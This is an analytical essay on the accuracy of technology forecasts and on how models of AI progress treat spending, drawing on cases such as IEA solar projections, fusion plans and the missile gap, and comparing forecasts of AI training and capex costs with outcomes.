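Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as a success if its date was wrong by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period, which is three years for a ten-year forecast. Mullins, one of those colleagues, later applied the same rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) to predictions made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to spacecraft. She collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. Random guesses would have succeeded 21 per cent of the time. About one in six forecasts succeeded in Gordon and Helmer's Delphi study, the source of the forecast of a Mars landing by 2000, which is no better than guessing. In a NASA study that extrapolated trends, 68 per cent succeeded.

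Kott and Perconti (2018) reported much higher scores in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 predictions about the year 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior Army scientists to grade the predictions.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average grade of 2 or better out of 5 | 45% |
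| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on many subjects, 10 or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | A system tested, on sale or in use in any country | 76% (average grade) |

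Much of the spread probably comes from the different scoring rules. Kott and Perconti would count a weapon as a success if one country had tested it, even if no army had bought it. The subject of the forecasts also matters. In their study, forecasts about sensors, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. They note that Albright found a similar gap, with about 80 per cent of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications correct and fewer than half in the other fields. Albright attributed this to the steady trends that the costs and capabilities of computers were already following in 1967.

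### Why the scores cannot separate money from difficulty

None of these studies records whether a failed forecast was wrong about technical difficulty or about investment. Mullins coded six attributes of each forecast, such as its method, subject and time frame, but not the cause of any error, and found no combination of attributes that predicted accuracy. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a wider review of this research, concluded that very few studies had been designed to show what made forecasts accurate, and that many old forecasts were too vague to check.

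Grading forecasts as right or wrong does not show why they failed, and some fail even when nothing technical stands in their way. Kahn and Wiener's worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation, which nobody knows how to do, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Nuclear excavation was technically possible, since the United States had dug an enormous crater with a nuclear device in 1962, but it failed mainly because people would not accept the fallout. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, gives a milder example from the same period, writing that automated department stores were feasible, "but we don't want them".

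Researchers also lose information when they prepare forecasts for scoring. Kott and Perconti turned statements of the form "if research on Z goes well, X is possible by 2020" into "X will be available by 2020". Mullins excluded forecasts that made one event the cause of another, because nobody could verify them. Preparing Vannevar Bush's 1942 forecast of the atomic bomb in this way would have removed its most useful part, the condition about priority for materials and workers.

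Kott and Perconti tried to keep politics out of their scores. They wrote that technology and military-political developments "deserve to be forecasted separately", so they asked whether a system was ready rather than whether armies had adopted it. But somebody still has to pay to build and test a system before it is ready. They also acknowledged that they did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which would probably include many unforeseen surges.

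Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasters were as likely to give a date that was too late as one that was too early. However, Mullins could measure an error in years only for events that had happened, which was the case for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. The comparison leaves out forecasts of events that never took place, such as a Mars landing. The finding therefore makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

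### Solar power

The large samples do not record why forecasts were wrong, so the best evidence on investment comes from forecasts of things somebody has to pay for. The longest series of such forecasts is in the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA measures solar capacity in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is about the maximum output of a large nuclear reactor.

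| Outlook | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW installed in 2024 | 180 GW by January 2015, about 2,200 GW by the end of 2024 |
| 2018 | New capacity falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | Over 600 GW added in 2025 |
| 2025 | Average of 540 GW a year to 2035 | Over 600 GW added in 2025 |

The early figures come from pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth of wind* (2015) and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The latest projection comes from a 2025 article in the same magazine, and the recent outcomes come from the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026*. The 2010 projection was too low by a factor of twelve.

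In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey writes that the IEA raised the starting point of its projections each year to match the latest installations, then assumed that installations would stay near that level. He infers that the agency treated government policy as the main reason people bought solar panels, and so expected no further growth without stronger policies. He finds this inconsistent because existing policies had already produced years of growth.

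Other forecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale. In 2019, the research firm BloombergNEF expected 124–157 GW of new solar in 2021, and later raised this to 160–209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that most academic and professional forecasts assumed a slowdown, for reasons such as the difficulty of storing power for the night.

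A reasonable defence of the IEA is that energy scenarios describe what might follow from certain assumptions and are not predictions, as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025), a think tank, points out. A scenario based on old subsidies has not failed if governments adopt new ones. But the main scenario in the IEA's 2017 and 2018 outlooks already assumed that governments would renew expiring policies, and it still showed growth stopping almost at once.

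Cheaper panels probably explain only part of the solar error. Koomey estimates that panels become 20 to 25 per cent cheaper each time the total ever made doubles. Twelve times the projected capacity is about 3.6 doublings, which would make panels 55 to 65 per cent cheaper than at the capacity the IEA expected. A dollar would then buy two to three times as much, so buyers must also have spent several times more than the projection implied. This rough estimate assumes that the IEA was right about how fast costs fall with production. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most energy models have overestimated the cost of renewables as well as underestimating how much people would build, so technical error may account for a larger share. The two errors also reinforced each other because investment in solar was endogenous, with more buying making panels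 cheaper and so attracting more buyers.

### A fusion plan with five budgets

Fusion power has a reputation for always being thirty years away. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for reactors that hold hot fuel in place with magnetic fields, and its planners gave a different date for each level of funding:

| Level of effort | First demonstration power plant |
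|---|---|
| Maximum effective | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Constant funding | Possibly never |

Congress passed a law in 1980 that called for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but it never provided the money. Funding for magnetic fusion peaked in the mid-1980s at about $470 million a year and had fallen to about $230 million by 1997, a drop of roughly two-thirds after inflation. This was below even the plan's constant-funding case, and the United States has never built the plant.

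The planners had not predicted which budget Congress would choose, so they did not make an investment error, but people who quoted 1990 or 1998 without mentioning the budget did. The 1976 dates were probably too early at any budget, judging by ITER, a large international fusion experiment. The countries building ITER agreed to pay for it in 2006 and hoped to start it up in 2016. In 2024 its managers proposed to begin research operations in 2034, about eighteen years after the original target, even though the engineers had received most of the funding they asked for.

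### The COVID-19 vaccine

In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, the head of the US institute for infectious diseases, said that a Covid-19 vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. The fastest vaccine until then, for mumps, had taken about four years. In late June Patrick Kane and colleagues asked 28 vaccine experts when a vaccine would be available to the general public in the United States or Canada. On average, their best guess was September or October 2021, and the earliest date they thought plausible was June 2021. American regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, and every American adult was eligible for one by 19 April 2021.

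Most of the June error looks technical, because the experts in Kane's survey already knew about the American government's heavy spending. In May it had announced Operation Warp Speed, a crash programme with a budget of nearly $10 billion, which paid companies to manufacture doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The experts seem to have underestimated how much time this would save, or how well the vaccines would perform. Infections also rose so quickly that autumn that the trials soon had enough cases to produce a result. Investment may explain more of Fauci's smaller error, because he made his estimate before the programme existed.

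### The missile gap

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about Soviet missiles. In February 1960 it estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, it cut the figure to 10 to 25 launchers. The true number seems to have been about four. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the danger of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

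The analysts were right that Soviet engineers had a working missile, versions of which launched Sputnik and later Gagarin. But it was huge, took hours to fuel and needed an elaborate launch site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of producing missiles like sausages while his government built very few and waited for a better design. The missile had technical faults, but the analysts erred mostly by assuming that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as they estimated it could.

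Twelve years earlier, the CIA had predicted that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb almost four years later than it did. Analysts studying the same secretive country thus underestimated its commitment to the bomb and later overestimated its commitment to another weapon.

### Too little investment, or too slow to see change?

These forecasts erred in both directions, so they do not support a general bias towards expecting too little investment. The IEA expected too little solar power, but American intelligence expected too many missiles, and space planners of the 1960s expected far too much funding for Mars.

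A tendency to treat the present level of effort as normal fits these cases better. The IEA projected that solar installations would stay near their latest level, and the Mars planners did much the same with NASA's budget. The missile analysts are an exception, because the Soviet Union had hardly any missiles from which to extrapolate, and they instead assumed the worst about a rival. Solar power is also a poor example of missing a change of trend, since forecasters wrongly expected a change when the trend in fact continued.

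Extrapolating solar power's past growth rate would also have given a wrong forecast. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) notes that the world's use of solar energy had grown by 42.5 per cent a year for three decades, and extrapolates to solar supplying 20 per cent of all energy in 2027. If capacity had grown at that rate from 180 GW in January 2015, it would have reached about 8,900 GW by the end of 2025, roughly three times the actual figure of about 2,800 GW. That error is still much smaller than the IEA's. Expecting change does not improve forecasts in general, either. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that Americans who predicted the status quo were about as accurate as those who predicted change.

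The selection problem applies to these series as well, because people remember them as mistakes. Three researchers who checked every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 write in pv magazine that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Those projections are less well known. The well-known misses show that investment errors run in both directions, but they cannot be used to estimate how often forecasters get investment right.

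## How models of AI progress represent spending

The IEA's solar projections depended on an assumption about buyers that few readers would have noticed. Forecasting AI from the growth of computing requires a similar assumption about how much developers will spend. Some forecasters left spending out, and others set its future path in advance. In more elaborate models, spending jumps when AI proves useful, or is calculated from what a far-sighted investor would pay.

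A simple test shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that developers suddenly spend twice as much as a forecaster expected, and that spending then stays at double the expected path. By the earlier formula for the wait, the goal comes forward by

time gained = ln 2 / ln(s·p·a)

where s·p·a is the yearly growth of effective compute. If effective compute doubles each year, the gain is one year. If it grows tenfold, the gain is under four months.

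### What a fixed sum will buy

Early forecasters estimated when a fixed sum would buy a computer as powerful as the human brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also charted how much computation $1,000 would buy, and expected it to match a brain around 2020. According to *GATE*, these forecasters thought large breakthroughs would follow once raw computing power came near such thresholds.

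Moravec's two dates imply that a budget 10,000 times larger gets the machine about 20 years sooner, or about 18 months sooner for each doubling. But he did not predict which budget anyone would choose. His method is useful for estimating when ordinary people will be able to afford a machine, but much less useful for predicting when a rich company or a government will build one.

Even the falling price depends on investment, since somebody has to pay for research on better chips. GATE represents this with a version of Jones's equation for new ideas:

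yearly growth in price-performance = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

Here H is the price-performance already reached, R is spending on hardware research, and the other symbols are constants. If chipmakers doubled R, prices would fall faster. Someone using Moravec's method would notice the change only when the new prices appeared in the data.

### Spending on a set path

Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, treats spending as a separate input. Her estimate of the computation required rests on six comparisons with biology. Epoch AI gives the weight she put on each:

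| What the training run has to match | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A brain-sized network with quick feedback | 10^32 | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| A brain-sized network with slower feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| A brain-sized network with very slow feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
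| All animal brains since the first neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts during training. Feedback is slow when it takes a lot of data to tell whether an adjustment helped.

Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, then estimated what a company might pay for one in 2040. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she reasoned that leading AI companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and market values close to $1 trillion, and could perhaps borrow half their market value. A company might therefore put hundreds of billions of dollars into a project to build transformative AI. The whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the computing for its final training run, so she settled on $100 billion for that run.

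A hundredfold rise in 15 years means spending doubles about every 2.3 years. Cotra's argument for the years to 2040 gives a doubling time of two years, while the XPT comparison lists 2.5 as her input. Rounding to two years puts the cost of the largest run in 2040 at $181 billion, and rounding to 2.5 puts it at $64 billion.

She expected growth to slow as spending approached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output, a ceiling she took from the Manhattan Project and Apollo. After that, spending would rise with the economy at 3 per cent a year. A simplified version is:

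spending in year t = the smaller of $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025)/2) and 1% of GDP

If American output was about $24 trillion in 2025, spending reaches the ceiling around 2042, at some $400 billion.

Cotra also expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount required every 2 to 3.5 years. If algorithms halve it every three years and a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, developers can afford the network with quick feedback in about 2039 and the one with slower feedback in about 2048.

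If spending doubles in 2030, the 2039 date moves about ten months earlier, but the 2048 date does not change, because spending reaches the ceiling two years sooner and is then the same as it would have been anyway. Raising the ceiling to 2 per cent of GDP would move the 2048 date 15 months earlier. In Cotra's full model, growth tapers off, so the benefit of an early surge would fade more gradually. But her median date was 2050, late enough for the ceiling to matter a great deal.

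The Bio Anchors forecast also doesn't change when spending surges unless someone updates its inputs. Updating them can move the date by decades, as in the XPT comparison. Many of the tournament's forecasters started from current costs and added a modest multiplier. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and their median answers imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, reaching roughly $300 million in 2050. Cotra's ceiling for that year is about $500 billion. Putting the superforecasters' figures for spending, hardware and algorithms into her model moves the median from 2050 to about 2090. The doubling time of spending accounts for more of that difference than any other input.

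Epoch AI's Direct Approach, an interactive model from 2023, has much the same structure as Bio Anchors, and a doubling of spending works the same way in both. It replaces the biological comparisons with estimates based on how AI performance has improved with computation. Its default inputs continue historical trends and give a median date of 2036.

### Investors who wake up

A fixed spending path does not account for investors who change their minds when they see what AI can do. Davidson (2023) added that response in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. According to the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, where he worked, his best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective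 compute as the 20 per cent level. The median time between the two levels in his simulation is three years.

Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's economic potential once it has automated about 6 per cent of cognitive work, so investment accelerates from that point. Their money pays for more computing and better algorithms, which lead to more automation. AI systems also begin to do some of the research, which speeds up progress further.

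How much time a surge in spending saves therefore depends on when it comes. A 10,000-fold increase in effective compute over three years is about 21-fold a year, so doubling spending during that period brings full automation forward by less than three months. If effective compute grows only as fast as in the Bio Anchors example before the wake-up, doubling spending then brings the wake-up and everything after it forward by about ten months. According to Astral Codex Ten, a later review found that both Cotra and Davidson underestimated the growth of effective compute, so a doubling probably saves less time than these figures suggest.

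Davidson's threshold represents the argument that investment follows technical feasibility. It improves on a spending path that ignores technical progress, but the 6 per cent figure is a guess about what will persuade investors. The surge in chip buying in 2023 may have owed more to ChatGPT, which millions of people could try, than to any estimate of how much work AI could automate.

### Investors who look ahead

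GATE sets spending through an imaginary planner for the world economy, rather than a fixed wake-up point at which investment speeds up. The planner divides output between consumption and investment in chips, hardware and software research, and other capital. It tries to maximise the total value of consumption over time, so it will pay now for automation that arrives years later.

The share of tasks that AI can do rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, from the level where automation starts to spread to the level where it is complete. If the second level is 10,000 times the first, each doubling of effective compute automates another 7.5 per cent of the tasks that were not yet automated at the start. More automation raises output, which leaves more to invest.

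Buying chips quickly costs more than buying them slowly. Compared with the price of a very gradual expansion, the planner pays

((1 + x)^χ − 1) / (χ·x)

times as much for each unit of computing. Here x measures how fast the stock of computing is growing, and χ sets how steeply costs rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to get from construction to production. Take χ = 3, and let x be one year's purchases as a share of the existing stock. Adding a tenth to the stock then costs 10 per cent more per unit, while buying as much again as the whole stock costs 2.3 times as much. A planner already expanding at the faster rate who doubled the budget would get only 47 per cent more chips.

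GATE also allows for chips wearing out or becoming obsolete, at about 30 per cent a year. About 40 per cent of the chips from a one-year surge would be left three years later, although the models trained on them would keep their abilities.

GATE determines investment within the model, so something else in the model must change for spending to double. For example, if the planner learns that AI can automate more than expected, that information both raises spending and changes the expected date of automation. A user could instead force the planner to spend twice as much, but rising costs would make the extra money less effective than in Bio Anchors.

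An optional version of GATE shows how new information could cause a surge in investment. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks and an equal chance that it will reach all of them. The planner's beliefs do not change until AI reaches 30 per cent, because the evidence up to that point is the same in both cases. Once automation passes 30 per cent, the planner becomes certain that full automation is possible and makes a new investment plan. The wake-up that Davidson had to assume therefore follows, in this version, from what investors believe and observe.

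GATE's investment figures are far higher than actual spending. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project had commitments of $500 billion. The model's planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that value. Adding the uncertainty just described and research benefits that investors cannot keep for themselves reduces the first year's investment only from 24 to 15 per cent of world output.

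Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap, including expected regulation, doubts about the cost of automating physical work, and investors' tendency to follow one another. They also allow that GATE may be missing something investors can see, and find it hard to identify the main cause. Epoch AI had already called a similar result unrealistic when it launched GATE, and its user guide describes the outputs as conditional forecasts rather than Epoch AI's own predictions. GATE offers a reason why investment might surge, but it is a poor guide to how large the surge would be.

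### The AI Futures Model

Some later forecasters have gone back to setting the path of computing in advance. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters supply the growth of computing as a series of figures, and their 2026 update used a series from the previous December. One of them had since come to expect more capital expenditure on AI, and listed this among the things he had to allow for outside the model.

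The 2026 update also uses revenue in one of its three methods for estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI. The forecasters extend this trend to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder. They think growth will soon slow from about tenfold a year, and use median rates of five- to sevenfold.

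This method uses revenue only as an indicator of capability, not as a source of money for more chips. If customers suddenly doubled their spending, the method would move its forecast for the Automated Coder four or five months earlier but leave its figures for computing unchanged. Revenue can also be a misleading indicator, because a company might raise it by moving chips from research to serving customers, which would slow its research.

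A sudden doubling of computing has a more direct effect. If effective compute is growing tenfold a year, the doubling saves three to four months, and perhaps more if the extra experiments produce better algorithms. Part of the gain is delayed because, in the 2026 version, the company must train a new model before it can benefit from those algorithms.

The same forecasters offer a simpler calculation with no term for spending. One of them estimated that AI was making coding at AI companies twice as fast as normal, and that the increase over normal speed was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed, which on these figures is 21 months away. A surge in spending would change this forecast only after someone observed faster coding.

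### When computing slows down

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect progress to computing more tightly. They forecast the time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability. The horizon for 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They start from two equations:

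time horizon = F(A·C)

yearly growth of A ∝ A^(−β) × E^λ

C is the computation used for training, E is the computation used for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Whitfill and colleagues combine this with the steady growth of computing and time horizons up to 2025, and conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so if computing grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

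A sudden doubling of computing takes effect in two steps. Their estimates imply that training with twice the computation multiplies the time horizon by about 1.4, equivalent to roughly three months of progress at the old rate. The added computing also allows more experiments, which then improve the algorithms and add about three more months if λ/β is near the 0.95 they cite for OpenAI. If research staff also limit progress and hiring does not speed up, the total gain falls to about four months.

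Whitfill and colleagues focused on a slowdown. They used OpenAI's spending forecast to 2030, as reported by The Information, in which computing growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed more because more of the wait falls in the slow period. Doubling computing in those years would also save more time than doubling it today.

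Whitfill and colleagues checked their theory by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose with computation at about the same rate in both, though the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models. They do not consider this apparent decline decisive. If returns really are falling, the slowdown delays the point at which models can complete week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

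The forecast also depends on computing power remaining the main limit on research. If AI systems could keep improving their own algorithms without more chips, a slowdown in spending would matter much less. The data end in 2025, before the faster progress in pretraining that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in OpenAI's models.

### Governments, lenders and chip shortages

Users can enter a government decision into some of these models, but none predicts when a government will act. In GATE, users can add taxes on chips and limits on training runs. The AI Futures forecasters can simulate policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development, but their main forecast dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible.

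A government might also spend more. Epoch AI separately estimated that one training run could use 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4, if the United States spent as large a share of its output on AI computing as it did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. The calculation assumes ample political support, which forecasters of a Moon landing could not judge in 1960. GATE's planner also has no rivals. In terms of Scherer's rule, the value of success comes from future consumption, so a foreign breakthrough or a war cannot suddenly raise it.

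The models represent a collapse in financing even less well. Cotra considered companies' cash and borrowing power when she chose her spending path, but a later fall in share prices does not change the path. When technology companies lost much of their value in 2022, she made the adjustment herself, judging a $1 billion training run by 2025 less likely. GATE has no lenders, interest rates or competing firms, so its planner cannot run out of credit. Even in the version with uncertain investors, full automation always turns out to be possible and new evidence can only rule out the more pessimistic beliefs, so investors cannot face lasting disappointment. Whitfill and colleagues' method can include a collapse, but the user has to supply its date and depth.

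GATE comes closest to representing a supply shortage, because it makes rapid expansion more expensive. But that cost rises smoothly, and Epoch AI lists electricity and advanced chip manufacturing among the limits it has not yet modeled explicitly. Some XPT forecasters worried about a war over Taiwan, which could cut off chips that couldn't be replaced in time at any price. Bio Anchors and the projections by Whitfill and colleagues set the price of computing in advance, so a developer that doubles its budget always gets twice as much computing. If every developer did this in the same year and chipmakers responded by doubling their prices, both methods would still give an earlier date.

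## Predictions of AI spending compared with what was spent

Most of these models rely on somebody's judgement about future spending. Several groups have published such judgements, and some are now old enough to check.

Cotra and the forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) predicted the cost of the largest training run. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also runs LEAP, a monthly survey that has asked experts about private investment in AI companies. Financial analysts predict capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. They mostly follow the hyperscalers, the few largest cloud companies. *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025), a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce, also covers three Chinese cloud companies.

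| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra | A $1 billion training run by 2025 | About $490 million |
| October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | $35 million for the largest run by the end of 2024 | About $390 million |
| Start of 2024 | Wall Street analysts | Hyperscaler capex up about 20% in 2024 | Up more than 50% |
| Start of 2025 | Wall Street analysts | Hyperscaler capex up about 20% in 2025 | Up more than 50% |
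| 2025 | LEAP experts | $260 billion of private AI investment in 2030 | Just under $300 billion in 2025, in the same dollars |
| October 2025 | TrendForce | Capex of eight cloud companies up 24% in 2026 | Up 106% for nine companies, on its latest estimate |

All the predictions except Cotra's look too low so far. But the costs of training runs are outsiders' estimates, and part of the rise in capital spending in 2026 came from more expensive memory chips.

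### The $35 million training run

About 30 superforecasters answered XPT's question about spending on the largest AI training run. Their median forecasts were $35 million for 2024 and roughly $300 million for 2050, which implies growth of about 9 per cent a year. They could revise their answers until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the reasons the teams gave. Some forecasters thought the cost of the largest runs had stayed around $10 million for several years. Big technology companies were cutting costs at the time, and some of their recent spending on computing might have been for status. Others expected a shortage of data to keep language models small, or cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset any growth. Some thought costs would be limited because developers would be unwise to let an experiment run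 for more than a few months. Those who expected more spending pointed to competition between rich companies, the money useful AI would earn, and the chance of a national megaproject.

OpenAI had already passed the superforecasters' $10 million figure for 2024 before the tournament closed. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until the following March. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the training run cost $40 million, counting electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up.

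The largest training run of 2024 was probably GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The geometric mean of each range gives a cost of about $390 million, eleven times the forecast, and even the lowest values give $130 million. Estimates based on rental prices are on average about twice as high as those from the method used to estimate GPT-4's cost at $40 million, so a comparable estimate for GPT-4.5 is about $200 million.

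Most of the error for 2024 probably came from the starting point. An increase from $10 million in 2022 to $35 million in 2024 means costs almost double each year. In 2024, Epoch AI found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which is not much faster, although its more recent estimate is 3.5-fold. If the superforecasters had started from GPT-4's $40 million, the same growth rate would have given $140 million.

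The superforecasters' predictions for later years were much less accurate about growth in spending. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training its Grok 4 model, released in 2025, which is more than they predicted for 2050.

Across the 38 XPT questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that continued the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities as well as its funding, giving an average chance of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI achieved on four tests. If spending follows technical progress, underestimating the progress could have led them to underestimate the spending, so the XPT results do not show that the spending error was a separate mistake.

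The superforecasters were too optimistic about carbon removal, however. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

### Forecasts that were too high

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was about twice the cost of Grok 4. She thought several companies were excited enough about AI to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little. She also thought it quite likely that someone would complete a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. GPT-4 cost roughly $80 million at rental prices, so developers may have reached the second level less than a year after her date.

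*The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts Epoch AI's data on the cost of training runs. By July 2026, the data still included no $1 billion run, and the most expensive run had cost about ten times as much as GPT-4. However, the data cover only some models, and Cotra's forecast included runs that companies kept secret, so it may have been more accurate than the published data suggest.

Cotra chose $1 billion partly because it fitted a trend OpenAI had published in 2018, in which the computing used in the largest runs doubled about every three and a half months. Continuing that trend would have produced a far worse forecast. Cotra's figures imply that AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II in 2019, cost about $1 million. If computing had kept doubling every three and a half months for five years, while a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing each year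 as the year before, the largest run at the end of 2024 would have cost about $27 billion. With a doubling time of six months, which later analysis of more data supports, it would have cost $190 million.

The 2018 trend plainly could not last, because it implied that during 2028 the cost of a single training run would pass the yearly output of the United States. One XPT team cited a post by the research group AI Impacts in arguing that growth could not continue for many more years. The argument is sound, but it did not help forecasters predict when growth would slow or by how much. Knowing that nobody would pay $27 billion in 2024 did not help them choose between $35 million and $390 million. Growth in spending did slow, but spending still rose several-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

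### Spending beyond the final run

Forecasts of the largest training run also leave out most of what developers spend on computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million paid for the final training runs of its released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs accounted for about 23 per cent of the equivalent spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

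A developer can spend more on research while using less computing to train a new model than it used for an earlier one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's budget for research computing was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The gap is larger if it includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about a 90-fold increase, compared with about a tenfold increase in the cost of the most expensive single training run over roughly the same period.

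Cotra's forecast therefore looks better as a forecast of total spending than of spending on a single run. For 2040, she put the cost of a whole project at two to ten times that of its final run. If that ratio had already held in 2025, a $1 billion run would imply a total of $2 billion to $10 billion, a range that includes OpenAI's projected $9 billion. She seems to have expected companies to put more of the money into one run than they did.

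### Private investment in AI companies

In 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that private investors worldwide would put $260 billion into AI companies in 2030, as measured by Our World in Data. The survey gave $130 billion as the figure for 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* already reports $344.7 billion for 2025.

These amounts are probably in dollars of different years. Stanford HAI gives $151.5 billion for 2024, about 17 per cent more than the survey's figure. American consumer prices rose by about 16 per cent between 2021 and 2024, so Our World in Data was probably reporting in 2021 dollars. In 2021 dollars, the 2025 total is just under $300 billion, still more than the experts expected for 2030.

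The experts' forecast was reasonable given recent investment. Private investment in AI had fallen from $145 billion in 2021 to $104 billion in 2023, and by 2024 it was only slightly above its earlier peak. The experts expected it to double in six years, or grow by about 12 per cent a year, but it more than doubled in one year.

A few very large deals accounted for much of the jump. Investors made 28 deals worth more than $1 billion in 2025, compared with 15 in 2024, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in one of them. Stanford HAI dates that deal to March, and the LEAP survey began in June, so the experts could have known that 2025 was unusual. The total may fall again before 2030, as it did after 2021, and the forecast could then turn out to be about right.

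### Wall Street's estimates of capex

Analysts have had more chances to learn from their mistakes, because large companies report their capex every quarter. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) compares the consensus, the average of analysts' estimates, with actual spending. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied that hyperscaler capex would grow by about 20 per cent that year, but it grew by more than 50 per cent both times. Spending therefore rose at least 2.25-fold between 2023 and 2025, compared with the 1.44-fold rise that 20 per cent annual growth would have produced.

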